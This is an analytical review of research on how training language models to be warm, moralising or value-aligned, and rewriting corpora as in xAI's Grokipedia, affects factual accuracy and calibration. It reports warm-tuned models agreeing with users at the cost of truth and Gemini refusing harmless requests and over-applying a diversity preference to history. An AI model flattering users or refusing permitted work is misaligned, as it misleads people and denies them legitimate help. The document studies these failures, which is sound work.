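Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the new data contains, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a control. GPT-4o rewrote the same answers in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral), and the researchers trained three of the models on them. The change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and the type of question. The warm models' extra errors therefore didn't come from fine-tuning itself or from the choice of conversations. An earlier version of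 the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reached the same conclusion with two models, before GPT-4o was added. Warm and cold answers may still differ in ways other than warmth, such as length. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced their average rise in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The rewrites might also have contained factual errors. The researchers compared 50 of them with the originals, but even if all 50 were faithful, the true error rate could be as high as 6%, or about 220 of the 3,667 answers. However, the cold rewrites came from the same generator and did no comparable harm. It seems more likely that the models learned a warm manner and that the errors came with it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so a model trained on human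 text may have learned the two habits together.

Scores on MMLU and a test of school mathematics barely changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Most of the warm models could still pick the right answer from four options, but they were less likely to give it in a conversation. Testing only on MMLU would have missed this damage in four of the five models. The pretraining experiments could have missed similar damage, because Minder and colleagues tested their finished assistants on MMLU and not on TriviaQA.

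Training a model to moralise might do less harm than training it to be warm, or a different kind of harm. The warm models did worst when a kind person would have been tempted to agree with the user. A moralising model might contradict users more often, and might typically err by overstating how harmful something was. Testing this would require only a third set of rewrites of the same answers, with a moral comment in each. Training the open models took two or three high-end processors, so a university could easily afford the experiment.

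### Injecting values into answers

In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a two-way conflict between values and knowledge. They use "value drift" for the change in a model's values when it is trained on technical material, and "knowledge forgetting" for the loss or distortion of facts when a developer imposes a value.

To measure value drift, the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and scored the models' values before and after. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 52.2% to 57.7% on a mathematics test, and its values moved by 0.077 on the researchers' scale. The 0.6-billion-parameter model improved only from 36.5% to 38.1%, but its values moved by 0.119. Any deviation on the scale counts as drift, so some of this movement could be noise. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model stores facts and values separately.

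To measure "knowledge forgetting", the researchers had models rewrite answers to fit a target set of values, then used a program to estimate how far the original and the rewrite implied each other. A score of 1 would mean complete agreement in both directions. Despite its name, this measure is closer to the audits described earlier than to a test of whether models have forgotten the answers to factual questions.

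| Instructions to the rewriter | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A simple request | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Detailed rules about values and meaning | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Reason about the values first, then rewrite | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The more elaborate instructions lowered the score for every model, even though they included detailed rules on preserving the meaning. Gemini 3 Pro matched the target values best but preserved the meaning worst. In one example, GPT-4o added material about collective well-being and sustainable practices when rewriting advice about prioritising tasks.

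Some loss of agreement is unavoidable, since an answer about prioritising tasks doesn't imply the moral that a rewriter adds to it. When GPT-4o reasoned first, the score for whether the original supported the rewrite fell from 0.82 to 0.59, while the score for whether the rewrite supported the original rose from 0.72 to 0.77. The reasoning apparently made GPT-4o add more new material but drop slightly less of the old. An overall fidelity score would not show this difference, and a developer might well prefer one fault to the other.

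Chen and colleagues also trained a small rewriter, based on Qwen3-4B, with one reward for matching the target values and another for preserving the meaning. It scored 0.87 for consistency, better than any of the prompted models, and matched the values about as well as GPT-4o did with the simple request. This rewriter had an advantage because its reward was very similar to the test. Even so, training a generator for fidelity looks more promising than giving it a longer prompt. Nobody trained a new model on the rewrites, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the better ones would preserve recall.

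### Changing a single moral judgement

Factual damage would be much easier to avoid if a developer could change one moral judgement without affecting anything else. Ripa and Davies (2026) tried this in *CounterMoral* on GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. One edit made the model complete a sentence about cheating in an exam with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The main test used 300 such edits for each of four ethical theories. Four of the five editing methods almost always made the new judgement the model's first choice, while the fifth, a simple form of fine-tuning, did so 63% of the time.

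For each edit, Ripa and Davies also wrote ten prompts about similar acts for which the old judgement should still hold. On average, the edits changed the relevant probabilities by 0.0027 or less. The edits may have left these judgements almost untouched, but the small change could also be an artefact of the measure. Thousands of words could complete such a sentence, so the model may give any particular one a tiny probability. If an edit raised the probability of "creativity" from 0.0001 to 0.001, the word would become ten times as likely, but the measured change would be only 0.0009. That is the average change for LoRA, the method that spread the new judgements best. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their test is limited.

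Some edits also stayed local because they hardly generalised. ROME, which alters the weights in one layer, carried the new judgement over to a rewording of the same act only 27% of the time. An edit that doesn't carry over to another description of cheating is unlikely to change factual answers about schools. LoRA carried the judgement over 86% of the time, so its results are more interesting, but none of the questions in the experiment were factual. A useful test would be to ask the edited model how schools usually punish cheating, since a model edited to judge cheating favourably might also understate the punishment.

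### How post-training changes calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, expected calibration error rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 in the post-trained model.

GPT-4 is an old model, but later work has found the same problem in other models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically disrupts the calibration they had measured in base models. Huang and colleagues counted many high-confidence errors, which is consistent with that finding.

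In July 2026, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reported an extreme case. When a prompt called for a random choice among equally likely options, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap between the scores that set the options' probabilities exceeded 14, which corresponds to odds of

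$$e^{14} \approx 1{,}200{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

Raising the temperature to 2 halves the gap but still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1. The models could still describe the distribution but failed to sample from it, which the researchers trace to post-training.

This makes it harder to measure how rewriting affects calibration. A well-calibrated base model that writes many accounts of the invented market riots should have the crowd fire first in about 40% of them. An instruction-tuned model might have the soldiers fire first almost every time, yet correctly answer "about 40%" when a user asks how often the crowd did. Researchers would judge the second model badly overconfident if they inferred its confidence from repeated answers, but well informed if they asked it directly.

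The rise for GPT-4 was about 0.067, more than double the 0.03 that came from losing 105 hedges in the invented corpus. Ordinary post-training could therefore easily hide the effect of moral text.

### When samples drift towards an ideal

A model could also have the facts right and still confuse what is usual with what is desirable when it gives an example. People do something similar. In *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017), Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe found that people's idea of a normal amount of something, such as television per day, combines what they think is average with what they think is ideal. In *What Comes to Mind?* (2020), Bear, Knobe and three colleagues studied the numbers people think of first.

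| Topic | Average estimate | Ideal | First number to come to mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of television a day | 3.38 | 1.63 | 2.87 |
| High-school students who cheat in an exam | 33.00% | 2.17% | 19.50% |
| Middle-school students who suffer bullying | 17.59% | 0.81% | 19.46% |

On 29 of the 40 topics, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. Bullying was one of the exceptions.

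*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) adapted this design for language models. Its cleanest experiment uses an invented hobby called glubbing, so the model can't have learned anything about it. The prompt lists the hours that 100 people spend on glubbing, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, and gives each number a grade from A+ to D−. In one version more hours earn better grades, in another fewer hours do, and in a control the best grades go to the middle. The model then has to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours" or, in separate runs, report the average. The researchers ran each version 100 times with GPT-4.

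| What earns the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Mean of its samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More hours | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Fewer hours | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Hours near the middle | 45.01 | 44.95 |

To measure the drift, let $A$ be the reported average, $S$ the sample and $I$ the ideal. Sivaprasad and colleagues define

$$\alpha = (A - S)\times \mathrm{sign}(A - I),$$

which is positive when the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. When fewer hours are better, $A - I$ is positive and $\alpha$ is $44.99 - 36.50 = 8.49$. When more hours are better, $A - I$ is negative and $\alpha$ is $(44.94 - 46.72)\times(-1) = 1.78$. Both shifts were statistically significant, though the first was nearly five times as large. With random grades or none, the samples matched the list. The drift also appeared with other averages and other invented activities, and it survived instructions meant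 to remove it.

The experiment is directly relevant to moral commentary because its prompt leaves every fact intact and adds verdicts, as Minder and colleagues' corpus does. The verdicts still changed the examples that GPT-4 produced. A quiz would not have detected the change, because GPT-4 still reported the correct average. An assistant trained on annotated history might similarly give the right figure for child labour in 1840, but write stories in which the working children are older and better fed than most were at the time. The comparison isn't exact, since GPT-4 read the verdicts in its prompt and didn't train on them.

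Part of the drift may instead come from an ambiguous prompt. The prompt doesn't ask for a random draw or a typical case, so someone given a list of graded numbers and asked to pick one might reasonably assume that a good one is wanted. Asking for "a typical person's hours" would be a fairer test of whether the model confuses how things are with how they ought to be.

### Favourite numbers

The researchers also tested 15 models on 500 real topics. According to the 2025 summary of *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, samples again drifted towards the ideal the model had given. The drift was stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning or training on human feedback. When GPT-4 played a doctor and assigned recovery times, it chose times shorter than its own average more often than chance would explain.

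These results are harder to interpret, because models have favourite numbers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models asked to sample from a stated distribution chose numbers such as 7 and 42 too often, and that larger models had the same problem. An early version of Sivaprasad and colleagues' own study contains a striking example. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 gave these answers:

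| Topic | Average | Ideal | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lies a person tells in a week | 11.2 | 0 | 3 |
| Minutes on social media in a day | 144 | 30 | 3 |
| Calories a person consumes in a day | 2,500 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Hours of exercise in a week | 7.5 | 10.5 | 3 |

In the first three rows, the sample counts as a drift towards the ideal because less is better. But nobody thinks four calories a day is ideal, and GPT-4 seems to have given a small number whatever the question was. If most of the topics were bad habits, a model that did this would look idealistic. The later tests covered more topics, and this run may not represent them, but they would be more convincing if they had as many topics where more is better as topics where less is better.

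A model's preference for a particular number can't explain the glubbing results, because the samples moved up or down with the grades. This makes the artificial experiment better evidence than the realistic one. It shows that verdicts in a prompt can bias the examples a model gives, at least for that wording. Whether verdicts in training text do the same is still unknown. The summary also leaves open where the models' ideals come from, and the candidates it lists include the pretraining corpus and human feedback.

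The model's ideals don't always match people's. In the early version, the model gave zero as the ideal for 19 of the 40 topics, while people's average ideal was zero for only one. For the share of high-school students who drink underage, for example, the model's ideal was zero and people's was 13.71%. If a model's factual errors do lean towards an ideal, researchers need to ask the model what that ideal is, or they may look for the errors in the wrong place.

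### Training for truth can change values

Training a model to be truthful can also affect its political bias. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score possible answers during post-training, on several datasets meant to teach truthfulness. These models tended to develop a left-leaning political bias. Existing open-source reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, already had a similar bias, and it was stronger in the larger ones.

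The datasets might contain political material, true statements might share a style with left-leaning ones, or the evidence on some disputed questions might favour one side. The result alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that truth has a political lean or that the reward models learned anything false. But because training aimed at accuracy can also produce a political lean, finding one in a value-trained model is poor evidence of factual distortion.

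This bias could also affect the truthfulness filters that Nguyen and colleagues suggested adding to catch errors in rewritten web pages. A filter that shared it might reject accurate pages that sound conservative and approve less accurate ones that don't, which would introduce a political value into the training data. Before using such a filter on political history, a developer should test it on pairs of true statements that appeal to different parties.

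### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments probably underestimate how many facts a model would lose if its pretraining text were rewritten. A finished model may have read dozens of accurate accounts of the Duluth lynchings, so one vague dialogue won't make it forget that the victims were hanged from a light pole. A new model trained only on rewritten accounts that omit this detail would never learn it. The warm models' MMLU scores don't show that rewriting pretraining text preserves facts, because those models had already learned the answers from text that hadn't been rewritten.

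The effect of tone on accuracy could be smaller in pretraining than in fine-tuning. The warm answers that Ibrahim and colleagues used for training all had the same style, and each showed the model how the assistant should speak. In a large corpus, a moralising style would be one among many, and the model could learn which kinds of page it belongs to. Most pages also have no user to please, so they lack the situation in which the warm models did worst. Ji and colleagues' work also suggests that what a model learns from a small dataset is comparatively easy to undo.

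But pretraining can use far more text than fine-tuning. The warm answers total about 0.8 million tokens, and Minder and colleagues' reflections total about 2.7 billion, over 3,000 times as many. The values in those reflections survived post-training and became more visible after it, and any effects on factual accuracy might do the same. So the 7.43-point rise in errors can't be used as an estimate for pretraining, or even as an upper limit.

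An intermediate experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could continue pretraining several copies of one half-trained base model on accounts of invented events like the one at Varnholt, so that no copy could answer from its earlier training. Each copy would get one of four versions of the accounts: the originals, plain rewrites or moral rewrites, as proposed for SafeLM's pages, or the originals with moral commentary. After giving every copy the same post-training, the researchers could ask each one who fired first, how sure it was, and whether anyone went to prison.

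## Evidence from released systems that handle history and contested facts

Nobody has published an experiment like that one on a product in public use. Released systems can still show what kinds of factual error appear when a developer tries to make a model fairer or less biased. They are much less useful for finding the cause, because users see the combined result of pretraining, post-training, hidden instructions and sometimes a web search. Unless the developer explains which of these introduced a value, outsiders mostly have to guess.

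### Gemini's pictures of the past

In February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon got pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the system apparently refused to show white people. Google paused the feature after three weeks, and a senior vice president explained what had happened (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*).

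Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

A request for football players leaves open which people to show, so the developer has to choose, and a varied group is a sensible choice. For German soldiers in 1943, the historical record already determines who should appear, but Gemini applied the same preference for variety. A few Black men did serve in German units, so a single picture of one is historically possible. The error was mainly that such pictures appeared too often, which someone checking them one at a time could have missed.

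Google added this value after pretraining. Raghavan blamed the tuning of one feature, which used the image model Imagen 2 and was separate from Google's underlying models. He didn't specify whether "tuned" meant further training or an instruction that changed users' requests before they reached Imagen 2. Either way, Google could stop the errors by switching the feature off. It brought back pictures of people that August with the newer Imagen 3, at first for paying customers. Removing an instruction would not have fixed a distortion that came from altered pretraining text.

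The episode is therefore good evidence that a value instruction can override facts about a period, but it is not evidence about the effect of pretraining text. Generators also follow instructions, so one that rewrote history pages under a similar rule could put the same mistakes into a corpus, where they would be harder to find and remove.

All this depends on Google's account of its own failure. In a staff note quoted by NPR (Michigan Public, 2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and launch procedures.

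### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

In June 2025 Elon Musk announced a much larger project, in which his company xAI would use its model, Grok, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage", according to The Decoder.

Musk described the aim as accuracy and didn't mention moral guidance. But on contested subjects somebody has to decide what counts as an error, and values can easily influence that decision. The Decoder also reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, to instruct it to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said it was unauthorised.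 Users might discover an instruction like that in a system prompt. If a generator had followed it while rewriting a corpus, the new pages would omit the criticism.

Musk later said that Grok looks at a page, labels what is "true, partially true, false, or missing", and rewrites it to remove falsehoods, correct half-truths and add context. TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presents this as a plan to clean up Grok's training data, and quotes Musk as saying it applies to books and websites as well as Wikipedia.

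Such a rewrite should be judged by whether its changes are true rather than by its fidelity to the source, because it is supposed to differ from the source wherever the source is wrong. The obvious gap in the Varnholt passage is who fired first. A careful generator would look for another account, fail to find one and keep the hedge "may have fired first". A generator under pressure to correct half-truths might treat that hedge as a half-truth and choose a side.

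### Grokipedia and its sources

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, on 27 October 2025. A few days later Musk described how the company had made it, on the podcast All-In's *Elon Musk* episode. xAI first trained a version of Grok to be good at critical thinking. It then had that model go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and add, modify and delete material, using whatever else was publicly available. Any slant could therefore come from Grok's training, its instructions for this task or the sources it found, and xAI hasn't published enough to tell these apart.

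Musk also said that propaganda often consists of statements that are technically true but give a false picture of a person or event. This fairly describes the harm of one-sided omissions, and it applies to his encyclopedia as much as to Wikipedia.

The largest comparison, *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles and matched them by title with Wikipedia's. It measured similarity using embeddings of overlapping chunks of text. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Their average similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the rest. Some articles were verbatim copies, and one on an Indian power station kept Wikipedia's typo, "Commissioned on 1996". Tuquero (2025), writing for PolitiFact, also found that many entries came almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that where the two differed, Grokipedia's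 sourcing was error-prone.

Grok's articles about elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia than its other articles did. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Grok concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's best articles, especially those on biography, politics, society and history. SafeLM's harm scores could concentrate rewriting in the same way.

Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared the citations:

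| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles with at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites scoring 0.6 or more on an independent reliability scale of 0 to 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows use Wikipedia's standards to judge Grokipedia, so the last row is a useful check. Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources, so more of its articles would contain a bad one by chance. But doubling the citations should raise the share of such articles from 0.6% to only about 1.2%. In Grokipedia's favour, 19 of its 100 most-cited sites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

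Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, but some of those citations might just document what its members believe. A statement with a bad citation isn't necessarily false, and the study counted sources and measured similarity without counting errors.

A year after Grokipedia's launch, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found many problems with it, but thought Wikipedia could learn from Grok's ability to find details in obscure parts of the internet. This mix of strengths and weaknesses seems plausible for a system that adds a lot of material with little human checking.

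### A wider political spectrum

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) measures slant in the biographies of 1,614 current and former American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between the two.

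In February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of the Democratic ones. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans and 0.001 for Democrats. It was 0.002 across all 98,013 biographies that the researchers could match, most of which were about people outside American politics.

They explain the difference by ideology. For 1,022 politicians they had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs roughly from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In November, lean rose about twice as steeply with this score on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. If $d$ is the score, the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia is approximately

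$$\text{shift} = 0.067 + 0.227\,d.$$

The shift is zero when $d$ is about −0.30, so on average only politicians more liberal than that move left. At $d = 0.5$ the shift is 0.18 to the right, and at $d = -0.5$ it is 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum instead of favouring a party. The stretching is real, but under the same formula a politician in the exact centre also moves right.

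Whether that is a distortion depends on whether Wikipedia was already slanted. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), describe an earlier study that found mostly left-leaning framings in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. Their own audit of 1,394 article pairs is the largest study of political ideology on the two sites that they know of. None of these comparisons has a neutral text as a standard.

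The classifier also can't distinguish text that takes a political side from text that describes someone who does. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion ban. Grokipedia's version begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's estimate of the probability that the author supports conservatives jumps from almost zero to almost one. The description is accurate, and many readers would find it helpful. A shift in lean is therefore poor evidence of a factual error.

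The sample goes back to Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, so asking whether a text about him supports "conservatives" is a little anachronistic. This hardly affects the main result, because the ratio was 2.02 among current members of Congress and 2.08 overall.

Koch and Posztos found no sign that Grokipedia favoured candidates whom Musk had supported. The 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent heavily shifted by 0.172, and the 31 in comparable races without its money shifted by 0.156. With groups this small, the study could have missed modest favouritism.

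### Whether any model has trained on it

Grokipedia is still not the retrained model that Musk promised. It grew to more than six million articles, and xAI apparently rewrote it in bulk on 14 March 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that it stopped processing corrections from about 24 April. They found no decisions from the following three months among 225,496 suggested edits. Even the article on SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, didn't mention the company's June stock market flotation. Before the freeze, Grok had accepted 76.5% of factual corrections. Updates had started again by the end of September, according to Monakhova, a reporter for the Russian site RB.RU.

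The documents about training are less informative. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) lists "data generated internally" among the pretraining sources and gives a pretraining cutoff of January 2026. That data could include rewritten text, but it could equally be programming exercises. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (July 2026) adds only that the company's own models produced synthetic data for "targeted training objectives". SpaceXAI's August version of the summary names Grok 4.3 as one of those models and lists other models as helping to fill gaps where specialised data was scarce, for example in reasoning, coding and safety. Neither version mentions Grokipedia or a rewritten corpus.

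Grok may have been trained on some of Grokipedia anyway. The encyclopedia was public before the January cutoff, and xAI's crawler was collecting public web pages throughout that period. But training on some of these articles along with the originals is very different from training on them instead of the originals. Nobody outside the company can say which happened, if either did. xAI has also been reluctant to disclose more. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave it no points for explaining how it crawled the web, and xAI sued to block a California law that requires summaries of training data (Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). A newer model, Grok 4.7, came out in September 2026 (Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

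Grokipedia can also reach users through AI systems that weren't trained on it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers by AI systems, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. In these cases the system looks up the article while answering, so any slant or mistake comes from the retrieved page and could disappear if the system used a better one.

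Wikipedia and Grokipedia would be useful for an experiment because Triedman and Mantzarlis released nearly all of Grokipedia's first version. Researchers could train one small model on Wikipedia articles and another on their Grokipedia counterparts, then ask both about facts that the rewrite changed. They would have to account for length, because the median Grokipedia article without the Wikipedia notice had an outline 4.6 times as long as the original's. The experiment would also measure the effect of changes Grok made as corrections, not of adding explicit moral lessons.

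### Testing models for anachronism

Most tests of anachronism in language models have covered facts or style. In 2024 Hauser and colleagues built the Hist-LLM benchmark from Seshat, a database in which historians and archaeologists record what past societies had and lacked. A typical question is whether a society had a certain technology in a certain period. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. For example, it put scale armour in Egypt about 1,500 years too early. Newer models would probably do much better.

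No value instruction caused that mistake. The model's training data presumably mentioned scale armour in ancient Egypt, and the model applied this to the whole of ancient Egypt. SafeLM's mention of trees in its account of the Duluth lynchings looks like a similar error.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens fine-tuned models that fooled an automated judge but not people. They also showed a modern model examples of period prose, but its output didn't match the style of the period. They tentatively concluded that a model may need to be pretrained on period text to represent past perspectives reliably.

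None of this measures anachronistic judgement, and there seems to be no established test for it. In a fairly simple test, researchers could ask a model to describe a Roman slave market or a Victorian workhouse, for example, without asking for an opinion. Historians would then mark whether each standard in the answer appears as a modern view or as one held at the time. They could check the views attributed to the period against sources, as with the claim about Calvin and freedom of expression.

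### Models that have read only old text

A few researchers have trained models only on text written up to a chosen year. Such a model can't have learned later moral views, so it allows a comparison that models trained on modern text don't.

Hayk Grigorian, a student in Pennsylvania, trained small models from scratch on London texts from 1800 to 1875. When he gave one of them an opening about 1834, it continued with a protest in London and mentioned Lord Palmerston. Grigorian checked and found that there had been protests that year and that Palmerston was then foreign secretary. This is a single passage from a model that also produced a lot of nonsense.

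A group led from the University of Zurich announced a larger project, Ranke-4B, in December 2025. Its four-billion-parameter models were each trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off years from 1913 to 1946. The researchers wanted to avoid "hindsight contamination", which occurs, for example, when a model that knows about the First World War describes the mood of 1913. They also tried to turn the models into chatbots without disturbing the moral views learned in pretraining. When asked about Adolf Hitler, the 1913 model made up an earlier German of that name. It had no knowledge of the real one, but keeping later events out of its training data hadn't taught it to admit ignorance.

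ProgressGym, a 2024 project by Qiu and colleagues, covers nine centuries with 18 models. These are less suitable as a comparison because the researchers further trained modern Llama models on old text, so even the thirteenth-century model had already been trained on text about human rights.

Even the cleaner models give a moralised picture of the past. Victorian writers moralised constantly, and the training data for a model built on American books from before 1850 would include Weems's story of the cherry tree. The models also don't show what most people thought, because the surviving text comes disproportionately from people with the education and money to publish, which was Satia's point about listening to the powerful. A period model that defends child labour is repeating what people printed, which may differ from what the children thought.

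A period model also differs from a modern one in several ways at once. Grok 4.5 was trained on more than ten trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as a Ranke model, and digitized old books contain scanning errors and cover a different mix of subjects. Any of these might explain a difference in how the two models describe a workhouse.

A better test would be to train two period models on the same text and add modern moral commentary to only one corpus. If the model trained with the commentary then produced the claim that Victorian factory owners knew they were violating children's rights, the idea would almost certainly have come from the commentary, since nothing else in its training contained it. Researchers could not be so sure with an ordinary corpus. Training at four billion parameters would be expensive but feasible for a university, and smaller models might be enough for a first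 attempt.

### What governments require

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two conditions, which apply only to language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful, "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. They must also be ideologically neutral. One failure the order cites is a model, evidently Gemini, changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for applying the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

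China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to improve the accuracy of their models' output. Unlike the American order, they cover training data directly, and call for developers to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 adds technical requirements, including checks of training data for prohibited content.

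Both governments ask for accuracy and also have a view about which values threaten it. The American order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that distorts facts, and its critics say this is itself a political judgement. In China, the official account of events such as the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square limits what a model can say about them, and a developer can satisfy the rule on values by omitting them.

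The American order lets vendors disclose ideological judgements through documents such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A buyer could check the prompt for a change like the one an xAI employee made to Grok in February 2025. The prompt would not show values that a generator had written into the pretraining text, so the buyer would have to ask for the generator's instructions and a sample of the rewritten pages.
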